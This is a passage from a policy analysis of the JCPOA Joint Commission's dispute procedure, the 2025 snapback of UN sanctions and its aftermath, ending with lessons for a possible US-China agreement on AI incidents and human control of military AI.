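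Restoring sanctions was hard to reconcile with paragraph 26 of the deal, in which the American administration had promised not to bring back the listed sanctions, "without prejudice to the dispute resolution process". This most naturally means that it could restore them after a complaint had run its course. In its *Letter dated 11 May 2018 from the Permanent Representative* (2018), Iran went further and called the withdrawal a material breach of Resolution 2231. That claim depends on whether the resolution obliged states to carry out the deal at all, which is disputed.

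Only Iran could use paragraph 36 to complain about the American sanctions, and by then the United States had stopped taking part in the deal. The remaining seven participants could agree that Iran had a grievance, but none of them could lift the sanctions.

Iran also sought a binding ruling from the International Court of Justice, where it sued the United States on 16 July 2018 (Iran 2018). It challenged the sanctions under a 1955 treaty of friendship between the two countries, because the JCPOA gave the court no role. In October the court provisionally ordered the United States to lift restrictions on trade in medicine, food and aircraft safety parts. The United States announced the same day that it would end the treaty, and most of the sanctions stayed in force. A binding finding might therefore not have given Iran what it wanted.

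### What the remaining members offered Iran

The Joint Commission met at Iran's request on 25 May 2018, and foreign ministers met on 6 July and 24 September. According to Iran's Foreign Ministry, the ministers agreed in July that lifting sanctions, "including the economic dividends arising from it", was an essential part of the deal.

In the JCPOA, the EU had promised to end its own sanctions and to work with Iran on access to trade, finance and energy. It had not promised that European companies would trade with Iran. Once the ministers had agreed that the economic benefits were essential, Iran could argue that legal permission to trade was not enough.

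Iran counted eleven commitments in the July statement, including ones on payment channels and continued oil exports. In January 2020 Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, wrote that the Europeans had either not carried out their promises or produced no practical solution. The Europeans had certainly not replaced what Iran lost, but their governments could not order a bank to risk its American business.

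Iran could also take complaints to the commission's working group on sanctions. Under rules the Joint Commission set in 2016, Iran and the government concerned first had 30 working days to settle a complaint, and the working group then had another 30. A complaint could therefore take about twelve weeks to reach the full commission.

These steps suited disputes that one government could fix, such as an outdated entry on a European sanctions list. In May 2018 the government that could do so was the United States, which no longer took part. The Europeans had already lifted their own sanctions, so the working group had little to ask them to remove.

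The Europeans' main practical response was INSTEX, the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges, a company that France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up in Paris in January 2019. It was meant to let European and Iranian companies trade without sending money between Europe and Iran. For example, if a German company sold medicine to Iran and a French company bought Iranian pistachios, the French buyer would pay the German seller in euros, and the Iranian medicine buyer would pay the pistachio grower in rials.

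The method only works if trade between Europe and Iran roughly balances. Iran's main export was oil, which European companies had largely stopped buying because of American sanctions, so few European importers owed Iran money that could pay European exporters. INSTEX began with medicine and other humanitarian goods, which mattered to Iranian patients but could not make up for lost oil sales.

In a letter to the UN in August 2025, the E3 (2025) cited INSTEX as evidence of their "extensive efforts" to preserve the deal. INSTEX completed one transaction, for medical goods, in March 2020, and its shareholders closed it in 2023. The Europeans blamed Iran for obstructing it, but even if they were right, INSTEX completed no sales during the year that Iran says it spent waiting for help.

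### Iran's five steps away from the limits

Exactly a year after Trump's announcement, Iran began dropping its nuclear commitments. It announced a new step about every two months, which gave the Europeans time to respond before the next one. The final column shows what the IAEA had found by 11 November 2019, as the E3 later summarised it.

| Announced | Limit Iran stopped observing | IAEA finding by November 2019 |
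|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2019 | Stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water | 372.3 kg of enriched uranium; more than 130 tonnes of heavy water |
| July 2019 | Enrichment to 3.67 percent | Enrichment to 4.5 percent |
| September 2019 | Research on advanced centrifuges | Several linked groups of advanced centrifuges under test with uranium |
| November 2019 | No enrichment at Fordow | Enrichment at Fordow had restarted |
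| 5 January 2020 | Number of centrifuges | Announced after the report |

The 372.3 kilograms in the E3's notification is probably the mass of uranium alone, although the notification labels it uranium hexafluoride. In their letter of 8 August 2025, the E3 described a later stock of 8,400 kilograms as more than 40 times Iran's limit, which is correct only if the 8,400 kilograms is uranium alone. The limit was 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. Iran was therefore probably already more than 80 percent over the limit in November 2019, rather than about a quarter over, as the label implies.

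Iran gave two justifications. It had stated in paragraph 26 that it would treat renewed American sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". It also claimed to have completed the complaints procedure in paragraph 36 without a satisfactory result. Zarif added in his letter of January 2020 that Iran could reverse all five steps and would continue to cooperate with the IAEA.

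Iran broke the deal's limits one at a time as a form of bargaining, so that it could ask for economic help in exchange for restoring each one. If it had left the deal outright, as the United States had, it would probably have lost the support of Russia and China and whatever trade Europe could still offer. But Iran's uranium stockpile kept growing while the governments talked, and restoring the limits could not undo what its engineers had learned about advanced centrifuges.

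### The E3's complaint of January 2020

On 14 January 2020, nine days after Iran's fifth announcement, the E3 referred Iran to the Joint Commission under paragraph 36. In a joint statement published by the German Federal Foreign Office, they said that Iran's actions had left them "with no choice". They did not wait for another IAEA report, according to Agence Europe's *Germany, France and United Kingdom trigger dispute resolution mechanism of nuclear agreement*. A report was less necessary than usual because Iran had announced each step itself.

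The E3 insisted that they wanted to save the deal and were not joining the American campaign of "maximum pressure". Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, made this harder to believe when he suggested in a BBC interview the same day, "Let's replace it with the Trump deal", words that Zarif quoted back to the EU. Zarif had reason to complain, because senior officials had promised in paragraph 28 to support the deal in their public statements.

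The commission had until 29 January to resolve the matter. The Coordinator, Josep Borrell, extended the deadline five days before it expired. Borrell (2020), in *Statement by High Representative Josep Borrell following consultations with JCPOA participants*, reported agreement, "notwithstanding differences on modalities", that the issues were complex and needed more time. He set no new deadline. Iran Watch quoted him as saying on 4 February that he would "continuously postpone" the deadline because the aim was to keep the deal alive.

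All participants had a reason to accept an extension. Without one, any of the E3 could have taken Iran to the Security Council within weeks. The United States, as a permanent member, could then have helped force the return of UN sanctions, which the Europeans did not want either. The E3 would also have had to decide whether to restore their own sanctions, and Iran Watch thought restoring them would probably end the deal.

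An extension needed consensus, so Iran seems to have agreed to one, even though it denied that the E3 had made a valid complaint and said the procedure had never begun. On 29 January, the day the original period would have ended, Zarif wrote to Borrell that nothing in Borrell's statement meant that Iran had accepted the E3's request. He objected even to the words "triggering the Dispute Resolution Mechanism".

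The commission met on 26 February, 43 days after the complaint. World Nuclear News' *European leaders trigger dispute mechanism of Iran nuclear deal* had reported that the EU would call a meeting within 15 days. According to the E3, the Coordinator presented the February meeting as "a follow-up" to his January statement, and the participants expressed serious concerns about Iran's nuclear commitments. In June the E3 asked for a meeting of foreign ministers, which took place on 21 December.

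Iran made a referral of its own in July 2020, complaining about the E3's performance. Borrell confirmed this one. The E3 later argued that this was Iran's first use of the procedure and that it came more than a year after Iran began breaking the deal's limits. The July referral only slightly weakens Iran's claim that it had already completed the process. Paragraph 36 does not limit a participant to one complaint, and Iran could have said that its earlier complaint mainly concerned the United States.

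### Whether each side had really complained

Participants wrote most of the available evidence, often years later and while arguing about the return of UN sanctions. Iran claims that it began the procedure with a letter on 10 May 2018, and that the meetings of May and July were the procedure's first two stages. It cites further letters of 21 August and 6 November 2018 and 7 April 2019, saying it had used paragraph 36. The E3 replied in August 2025 that the other participants had recognised no Iranian complaint before July 2020.

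The E3's argument has little support in the text. Under paragraph 36, a participant only has to refer an issue to the commission and does not need the others to accept the referral. The Coordinator's job under Annex IV was to pass notifications on. Iran also fairly replied that if a complaint needed recognition from the other members, the E3's complaint would fail too, because Iran, Russia and China had all rejected it.

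It is less certain that Iran's first letter was a complaint under paragraph 36, because any participant could request a commission meeting without using that procedure. According to the statement issued after the 25 May meeting, as Zarif quoted it, Iran had requested the meeting to "review the implications" of the American withdrawal. The July statement fits Iran's account better because it refers to "unresolved issues", almost the same words as in paragraph 36. Iran had clearly invoked the paragraph by 21 August, nearly nine months before it stopped observing any of the deal's limits.

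Zarif also wrote that the E3 did not formally object to Iran's position until 21 June 2019. Their silence makes their later certainty less convincing, though it does not prove that they agreed with Iran. If they had told Iran in August 2018 that it was using the wrong procedure, Iran could have sent a clearer letter.

Russia later denied that the E3 had started the procedure at all. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Letter dated 29 August 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i.* (2025) claimed that the commission had never met to consider their complaint. Yet on 14 January 2020 the ministry had described the E3's move as a decision "to launch the dispute resolution mechanism", in a statement available from Iran Watch as *Comment by the Information and Press Department* (2020). The ministry objected that it saw "no reason for this step", but it did not deny that the E3 had taken it. Zarif did,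 however, cite a letter of 15 January in which Russia's foreign minister had supported Iran's objection, so Russia's later position was not entirely new.

The evidence favours the E3 on this point. They sent a letter citing paragraph 36, Borrell acknowledged it the same day, and the commission held a meeting that he connected to the letter. But the commission's minutes, which might show what the members discussed, were confidential. Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that follows the Council's work, gives another version, that the E3 "suspended" the process. The difference between a suspension and an extension mattered little in 2020 but more later, when the E3 had to show that they had made a good-faith effort to finish the procedure.

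### What the text allowed an injured party to do

The parties disagreed much less about the order of events. The United States restored its sanctions in 2018, and Iran exceeded the deal's limits in 2019. Russia stressed that Iran had kept to the deal for a year after the withdrawal, and the E3 also dated Iran's breaches from 2019. The harder question is what the American breach entitled Iran to do toward the countries that had stayed in the deal.

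Iran's strongest argument is paragraph 26. It covers exactly what the United States did, and it does not require Iran to complain first or wait for an answer. *Dr. Zarif Letter to UN Secretary General* describes this as an "immediate right" that Iran had chosen not to use straight away. However, the other participants did not explicitly grant Iran this right, because the text only records what Iran "has stated" it would do. Still, they agreed to include that statement and had almost three years to anticipate its consequences.

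Iran Watch thought the text supported the E3, because a participant had to go through the formal process before it could stop meeting its commitments. That reading of paragraph 36 is sound, but it does not address Iran's separate argument from paragraph 26. Iran could also reasonably argue that it had gone through the process, since the advisory board was optional and the ministers had met.

The E3 had kept their own sanctions lifted, and their grievance was that Iran's remedy for the American breach also took away the nuclear limits they had bargained for. Those limits protected every participant at once, so Iran could not enrich above 3.67 percent in response to the United States while still observing the limit for France. Iran answered that the E3 were also in breach because they had failed to deliver the promised economic benefits.

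Iran called the E3's complaint a "remedy against remedy" and argued that one participant's lawful response could not be grounds for another's complaint. This makes sense as a general principle, because otherwise every use of a remedy would invite a new dispute. But paragraph 36 does not include it, and allows a complaint whenever one of the six powers or the EU "believed" that Iran was not meeting its commitments.

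The JCPOA's text probably gave Iran grounds to stop performing its commitments and gave the E3 grounds to complain that it had stopped. Each side's case depended partly on whether the other had acted lawfully, and the JCPOA gave nobody the authority to decide that. The text also set no limit on how far a party could depart from its commitments. Iran called its steps proportionate, but the words "in whole or in part" allowed it to respond to the same sanctions by enriching uranium to 4.5 percent or to 60 percent.

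### The Vienna talks and the American delegation outside the room

Joe Biden won the presidency in November 2020 and wanted to bring the United States back into the deal. From April 2021 the remaining participants, who made up the commission, negotiated in Vienna under its European chair. Iran refused to meet the Americans directly because they had left the deal. The American delegation stayed elsewhere in the city, and the Europeans carried proposals between the Americans and the Iranians.

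The commission was useful here because it already existed, so its members did not have to decide who would take part or who would chair. Experts could also work separately on sanctions and on nuclear limits, much as the commission's working groups had done. But the arrangement was slow because Iran and the United States, which had to make the main concessions, exchanged every proposal through intermediaries.

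The Coordinator proposed packages in March and August 2022. According to the E3, Iran rejected both. The Russian Foreign Ministry blamed the West, and wrote that Iran had been ready to restore the deal in December 2022. Russia was not a neutral source, but both accounts can be true, because Western governments had lost interest by December. Iran had violently suppressed protests that autumn, and Russia was using Iranian drones in Ukraine.

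Several disputes that became public in 2022 were about matters the commission did not control. Days before the March talks broke off, Russia demanded written guarantees that the new sanctions over Ukraine would not affect its trade with Iran. Iran wanted the United States to take the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps off its list of terrorist organisations, a listing the JCPOA had not covered. By the summer, Iran also wanted the IAEA to close its separate investigation into uranium at undeclared sites.

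Iran also wanted an assurance that the United States would not leave the deal again under its next president. Biden could not bind his successor without Congress, and he had no realistic prospect of getting its approval. The deal was a political commitment, which had allowed Obama to make it in 2015 but now made it hard to restore.

Iran's demand for a guarantee was reasonable, but by refusing the packages it gave up the relief they offered. Even temporary relief might have been worth more to Iran than continued sanctions, unless it expected companies to stay away for fear of another withdrawal. Its experience with INSTEX and in the years after 2018 had given it some reason to expect this. The E3 could argue that Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew while Iran waited for a guarantee that no American president could provide.

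### What the delay was worth

The E3 complained in January 2020 but did not notify the Security Council until August 2025, stretching a procedure that could have finished in 35 days to more than five and a half years. Delaying was probably sensible in 2020, because it avoided a confrontation at the UN during Trump's first term and kept the remaining participants together long enough for Biden to try to rejoin.

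The delay did not stop Iran's programme. Paragraph 36 does not require the accused state to halt the disputed activity while others consider the complaint. By May 2025 the IAEA was reporting more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, including about 409 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent, and Iran had stopped allowing the agency to carry out the deal's extra monitoring. The E3 would have gained more from waiting if they had made the extension conditional on Iran freezing its stock. Iran might have rejected that condition, but the E3 could then have withheld the extension.

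The procedure also encouraged governments to put their positions in writing. Zarif's letter of January 2020 includes dates and quotations from earlier statements, and Iran sent it to the UN again five years later. But the parties' letters are a poor substitute for an official record, because outsiders saw mostly what each government chose to quote.

No change to paragraph 36 would have forced the United States to restore sanctions relief, but the drafters could have prevented much of the argument over who complained first. They could have required every complaint to cite the paragraph, and the Coordinator to publish the dates on which he received it and each stage ended. Borrell did something close to this for the E3 in January 2020, and for Iran that July. When Zarif asked him to give the same public recognition to Iran's complaint of May 2018, that letter was already 20 months old, and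 Borrell's own organisation was one of the parties Iran accused.

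## The return of UN sanctions in 2025 and the dispute over whether it was valid

The E3 took their complaint against Iran to the UN Security Council on 28 August 2025. They and the United States hold that the old UN sanctions returned 30 days later. Iran, Russia and China hold that the sanctions never returned, and that the Council's involvement ended for good on 18 October 2025. No court has settled the question, and governments have since acted on two readings of the law.

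### How the Council reversed its usual vote

A Security Council resolution normally needs nine of 15 votes, and Russia or China could have vetoed any new sanctions on Iran. To avoid this, paragraph 37 of the JCPOA set out a procedure that diplomats call snapback. After a complaint, the Council votes on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, and if it does not adopt that resolution within 30 days, the sanctions return. France, the United Kingdom or the United States could therefore restore the sanctions with a veto, and Russia and China could not use theirs to stop it.

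The UN Security Council made this legally binding in Resolution 2231, with the following timetable.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | A participant state notifies the Council of what it believes is significant non-performance |
| By day 10 | A Council member may submit a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted; if none does, the Council's president must |
| By day 30 | The Council votes on the draft |
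| Midnight Greenwich time after day 30 | Six old resolutions apply again, unless the Council has adopted the draft or decided otherwise |

The complaining state could stop the countdown by telling the Council that the issue was resolved. The EU could complain in the commission but could not start the countdown, because the resolution gave that right to a "participant State".

The returning sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts that companies had already signed with Iran, provided the contracts were consistent with both the deal and the old resolutions. On a plain reading, this did not protect a company selling goods that the old resolutions banned, even if the commission had approved the sale.

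Snapback was also hard to use in proportion to a breach. It would bring back all six resolutions at once, whether Iran had a few tonnes too much heavy water or enough enriched uranium for several bombs.

### The American attempt in 2020

On 20 August 2020, two years after the United States left the deal, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council of significant non-performance by Iran. He argued that the United States was still a participant for the purposes of Resolution 2231, because paragraph 10 names it among the "JCPOA participants" and nothing in the resolution removes a state from that list.

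Thirteen of the other 14 Council members, including the E3, rejected the US claim. They could point to Trump's own memorandum of May 2018, whose title began "Ceasing U.S. Participation in the JCPOA". Indonesia, which held the Council's presidency, took no further action, saying the members did not agree. The United States declared on 19 September that the sanctions had returned, but Secretary-General António Guterres said he could not act while their status was uncertain. Hardly any government enforced them, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

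The wording gave the American argument some support, but the argument would have let a state keep the right to punish Iran after abandoning its own commitments. According to the UN Security Council's record, the remaining participants later stressed that Resolution 2231 remained "fully in force".

The resolution does not specify who decides whether a notice is valid. If the American notice was valid, Indonesia's inaction could not have stopped the sanctions, because they return automatically when the Council adopts no resolution. In practice, the American attempt failed because other governments and UN officials refused to recognise it.

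### Thirty days in 2025

The E3 had to give notice by about 17 September 2025 for the 30 days to end before the resolution expired on 18 October. On 8 August they warned that they would give notice by the end of the month unless Iran negotiated or accepted a limited extension of the resolution, which would have kept snapback available.

To get the extension, Iran would have had to let inspectors back into its nuclear facilities, account for its highly enriched uranium and resume talks with the United States, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025). Iran did not take up the offer.

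On 28 August 2025, three diplomats at the UN forwarded the E3 ministers' notice (Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward, 2025, *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025*). The ministers wrote that Iran had more than nine "significant quantities" of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. The IAEA uses that term for an amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. Each government acted individually, so Iran would apparently have had to satisfy all three to stop the countdown to the return of UN sanctions.

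The date meant the process would finish before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October, as Security Council Report noted. Under the text, a Russian president could not have prevented the sanctions from returning. But Russia could have refused to submit a draft, which would have made the result look more like the failed American attempt.

South Korea, which held the Security Council presidency in September, introduced the required draft resolution on 8 September and delayed the vote while talks continued. A day later, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to resume cooperation, but did not publish the text. Iran would reportedly give an account of its highly enriched uranium before negotiating new inspection arrangements. Security Council Report pointed out that the agreement set no deadlines and that nobody could verify its implementation before the 30 days ran out. The E3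 did not withdraw their notice.

On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in the Council to keep the sanctions lifted, according to the United Nations' *Non-Proliferation* (2025). Denmark, France, Greece, Panama, Sierra Leone, Slovenia, Somalia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, while Guyana and South Korea abstained. The draft resolution was five votes short of passing, so it would have failed even without a veto.

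Russia and China drafted their own resolution to extend Resolution 2231 to 18 April 2026. Russia's first version would also have stopped the Council from considering the deal's implementation during the extension, which would have prevented the E3 from using snapback. Russia and China removed that clause, but the draft still included no concessions from Iran.

On 26 September every Security Council member voted as it had a week earlier, and the extension failed with 4 votes for and 9 against. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025) records that Sierra Leone wanted "concrete and timebound steps" from Iran. France's delegate said Iran had refused even a "minimal demand", which included disclosing where it kept 450 kilograms of enriched uranium. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the extension a genuine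 attempt to keep diplomacy open.

The deadline passed at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September, which was midnight GMT, so some accounts date the return of the sanctions to 28 September.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave notice | United States | France, Germany and the United Kingdom |
| Position in the deal | Had left in May 2018 | Still participants, though Iran denied it |
| Earlier complaint to the commission | None known | January 2020 |
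| Council's president | Took no further action | Submitted a draft |
| Vote on keeping sanctions lifted | None | 4 for, 9 against, 2 abstentions |
| UN Secretary-General | Declined to act | Later proposed members for the sanctions expert panel |

### Whether the E3 had lost the right to complain

Iran argued that the E3 were no longer participants because they had broken the deal themselves. *Letter from Seyed Abbas Araghchi Minister of Foreign Affairs* called participant status "a dynamic condition" that depended on complying in good faith. Araghchi's 27 August 2025 letter to the EU, circulated in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), accused the E3 and the EU of failing to restore normal trade and of imposing new sanctions on Iranian airlines, shipping companies and ports. He also objected that they had not condemned the American and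 Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

His complaint about 18 October 2023 has the most substance. The EU was due to take further steps on sanctions relief that day, eight years after the deal took effect, but did not. This is hard to reconcile with the E3's claim in their notice to have "consistently upheld their commitments". They had a better defence in paragraph 36, because their own complaint against Iran was still unresolved.

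But even if the E3 were in breach, neither the deal nor Resolution 2231 takes away a breaching participant's right to complain. Under Iran's argument, any accused state could have disqualified its accuser by alleging a breach. The same argument could also have disqualified Iran, which had exceeded the nuclear limits since 2019. Iran, Russia and China had kept working with the E3 in the commission long after the breaches they later cited, and the Procurement Working Group was still meeting in 2025.

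Iran's UN ambassador, Iravani (2026), in *Ambassador's Statement at UNSC Stakeout*, relied on the more general principle that a party in material breach of an instrument cannot claim rights under it. That principle comes from treaty law, and Araghchi had stressed that the JCPOA was not a treaty. It is also hard to apply when each side accuses the other of breaking the deal first.

The US attempt to restore UN sanctions in 2020 does little to support Iran's argument either. Unlike the United States, the E3 had neither announced that they were leaving the deal nor stopped attending the Joint Commission.

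### Whether the E3 had finished the dispute procedure

The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) said the notice contravened the deal's dispute procedure. Russia went further in a statement its chargé d'affaires sent to the Council (Polyanskiy, 2025, *Letter dated 29 August 2025*). It argued that going to the Council without completing the paragraph 36 procedure itself violated Resolution 2231, and that the notice therefore created no obligations for other states.

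Paragraph 37 of the deal requires a notice to include a description of the complainant's "good-faith efforts" to exhaust the dispute procedure. But the binding part of Resolution 2231 contains no such condition and only "encourages" participants to use the procedure. Russia could still argue that the Council meant to give effect to the whole of paragraph 37 and would not have let participants bypass it.

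The notice that Beutin and colleagues forwarded described the E3's efforts: their complaint of January 2020, the commission meetings and Vienna talks that followed, and seven rounds of meetings with Iran in the previous 12 months. It did not mention an advisory board, but that stage was optional.

A fairer criticism is that the E3 filed the complaint long before Iran built up most of the uranium described in their notice.

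The E3 could have avoided much of this argument by filing a new complaint in the spring or summer of 2025. Because the procedure had a 35-day limit, they could have filed as late as 8 August and still notified the Council in mid-September, just in time. Iran, Russia and China might have refused to take part, but they would have found it harder to claim that the procedure had never begun.

### Whether the resolution expired anyway

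China, Iran and Russia's *Letter dated 18 October 2025* (2025) called snapback "legally and procedurally flawed". The three countries also relied on Resolution 2231's expiry date, saying that all of its provisions ended after 18 October 2025, along with the Council's consideration of Iran's nuclear programme (quoted in Iran Daily's *Iran, China, Russia affirm termination of UNSC Resolution 2231*, 2025).

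Paragraph 8 of the resolution does provide for it to expire ten years after the deal took effect, but under paragraph 9 it does not expire if the old sanctions have already returned. The expiry date therefore can't settle the dispute by itself, because the resolution expired on that date only if the snapback three weeks earlier was invalid.

Iravani added that the Council had been too divided in September 2025 to decide anything, and that its inability to act could not validate the E3's claims. He overlooked how the reversed vote works. In 2015 the Council decided, with Russia and China voting in favour, that sanctions would return if it later failed to agree to keep them lifted.

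The E3 have the better case on the wording of Resolution 2231. For sanctions to return, it required a participant's notice and 30 days without a resolution to continue relief. Both conditions were met unless the E3 had lost their status as participants. Iran, Russia and China rely on requirements that the binding text does not contain. Their argument is more persuasive as a complaint about fairness, because the United States had abandoned the deal in 2018 and then voted in 2025 to punish Iran under it.

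### The end of the commission's work and of the channel

The procurement channel ended whether or not snapback was valid. A valid snapback would have terminated the paragraphs of Resolution 2231 that created the channel, and otherwise they expired on 18 October.

Governments disagree about what replaced it. For a German exporter, the old UN resolutions again prohibit many sales that the commission could previously have approved. For a Chinese exporter, whose government considers those resolutions dead, no UN restriction on nuclear sales to Iran remains, only national rules. (The exemptions for work at Fordow and Arak and for exchanging surplus uranium survived snapback, although the United States had bombed Fordow in June 2025.)

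The E3 gave up little by ending the channel three weeks early, since exporters had almost stopped using it.

The Joint Commission has no comparable end date. The JCPOA contains no clause dissolving it, and no participant seems to have formally closed it. But the commission had lost its role in reviewing sales, Iran no longer observed the nuclear limits the commission was meant to supervise, and the participants disagreed about who still belonged to the deal.

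### Sanctions without a chair or experts

The restored sanctions freeze Iranian assets, ban arms deals with Iran and penalise work on its ballistic missiles. The United Kingdom told the Council in September 2025 that every UN member must comply. Snapback also brought back the 1737 Committee, named after the 2006 resolution that created it, to oversee the sanctions, and authorised a panel of experts to investigate violations.

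Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions, but they could obstruct the sanctions committee, because all 15 Council members sit on it and UN sanctions committees decide by consensus. In March 2026 it still had no chair, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. The committee was supposed to report to the Council every 90 days, but France said two members had objected to its report, according to a United Nations transcript.

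Russia and China then tried to stop the Council from discussing the committee. They lost the vote 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, and could not block the discussion because permanent members have no veto over procedural questions. Pakistan's delegate complained that the dispute was also delaying the appointment of chairs for the Council's other subsidiary bodies.

The two governments objected again when the Council met in July. China's representative said the Secretary-General should stop submitting reports under Resolution 2231, according to a United Nations transcript. In September, the IAEA referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Kossaify (2026) reported in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* that China and Russia were still effectively blocking the committee. Any new sanctions in response to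 that referral would need an ordinary vote, which either country could veto.

On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the expert panel's mandate by a year, although 11 members voted for it. Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reported that Guterres had proposed experts for the panel but they were never approved. The panel had therefore not begun work when the veto blocked its renewal.

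Jennifer Locetta, the American deputy ambassador, accused Russia and China of trying to hide their own dealings with Iran. Russia's ambassador replied that the panel had no legal basis because snapback was illegal. Russia and China had consistently called snapback illegal since 2025, but both explanations may be true.

The drafters had protected only the return of the sanctions from a veto. Governments still needed Russian and Chinese agreement to appoint a chair, approve experts and extend the panel's mandate. An AI agreement with its own snapback could easily have the same weakness.

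France suggested forming a monitoring team with Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Governments had created a similar team for North Korea after a Russian veto ended UN monitoring there in 2024. By 1 October the United States was seeking a new multilateral body for Iran, according to *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026). Such a body could publish evidence of violations, but governments that reject the sanctions would have little reason to cooperate with it.

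### Inspectors kept out since June 2025

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let the IAEA into the damaged facilities since. The agency had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, a short technical step from the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. It can no longer verify where that uranium is or how much remains.

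In November 2026, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said that the agency had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter, according to The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026). The E3 and the United States said that no technical reason prevented visits to the other sites, while Iran blamed the attacks for the lack of inspections there.

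This loss of access began more than two months before the E3 gave notice of snapback, so snapback did not cause it. Snapback did not restore access either, although restoring it was one of the E3's conditions for the extension they had offered Iran. The Cairo agreement, which Russia had cited as evidence of Iran's flexibility, also failed to bring inspectors back to the bombed sites.

Iranian officials had warned that Iran might leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty if the sanctions returned. In July 2026, Iran's UN ambassador still described the country as a party to the treaty. Iran was therefore still legally required to accept inspections, but it refused many of the most important ones.

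### What might replace the commission

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. On 17 June, Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end the war and negotiate a final deal within 60 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026).

In paragraph 12 of their memorandum of understanding, Iran and the United States agreed to set up an "executive mechanism" to monitor the memorandum and, later, compliance with the final deal. Naharnet's *Full text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) reproduces the terms as an American official read them to reporters, so the wording may be slightly inexact. The text does not specify the mechanism's members, voting rule, inspection powers or complaints procedure. If only Iran and the United States were members and decisions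 required consensus, either could block any finding against itself.

The memorandum also committed the United States to ending UN sanctions on a schedule set out in the final deal, and provided for a binding Security Council resolution to endorse that deal. The United States cannot do either alone. If snapback was valid, France or the United Kingdom could veto a resolution to lift the sanctions again. Iran accepted a text that lists UN resolutions among the sanctions to be ended, although it maintains that those resolutions have already lapsed.

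The ceasefire broke down two weeks later, when the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated. The two sides still met in Doha on 30 June and 1 July to discuss carrying out the memorandum. On 10 July Iravani accused the United States of breaching the memorandum with further attacks on 7 and 8 July, and warned that Iran would stop meeting its obligations if the violations continued. With no working mechanism, each government judged the other's conduct itself.

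The 60-day period for reaching a final deal was due to end on 16 August unless the parties extended it. In late October, Qatar and Pakistan were trying to restart negotiations. NDTV Profit reported that the broadcaster Al Arabiya had described a draft that would have sent disputes over delays and alleged violations to mediators and guarantor states. China might have served as a guarantor and overseen the agreement. Each side would have made concessions in stages, after independent verification of the other side's concessions.

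A guarantor could hear complaints without being the accuser or the accused, which no member of the Joint Commission could promise in every dispute. But China would be an awkward choice for the United States because it had just helped block UN monitoring of Iran. The reported draft does not specify what would happen if the guarantors disagreed, or what they could do to a government that ignored them. The draft is known only from press reports, so its terms may have changed or may never have had both governments' support.

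By late November 2026 the talks were deadlocked, according to The Times of Israel. Neither the executive mechanism nor a group of guarantor states appears to have begun work.

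## Applying the commission's rules to an AI agreement among a few states

The United States and China reached two understandings on AI in the autumn of 2026, and neither appears to have a body that could hear complaints. If the two countries ever agree on limits, they will need such a body. The Joint Commission is one of the few examples of a small group of rival governments supervising limits on a dangerous technology.

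### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed on a dialogue about AI and a direct channel for reporting incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), says the dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel.

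The US and China left unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release (Reuters, *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*, 2026).

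A channel like this could help after an accident, when both governments want the same facts. It would help less if one government suspected the other of breaking a promise. American officials could use it to raise their suspicions, but no published term requires China to answer by a certain date or let anyone check the answer.

The two governments created standing boards for trade and investment but none for AI. They chartered the Board of Trade and the Board of Investment in May and put both into operation at the September summit. The White House described the investment board as "a structured channel" for dealing with specific issues, according to Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods*.

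Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said at one point that the agreement covered "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another that "no major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that chooses its own target might break the first version but not the second.

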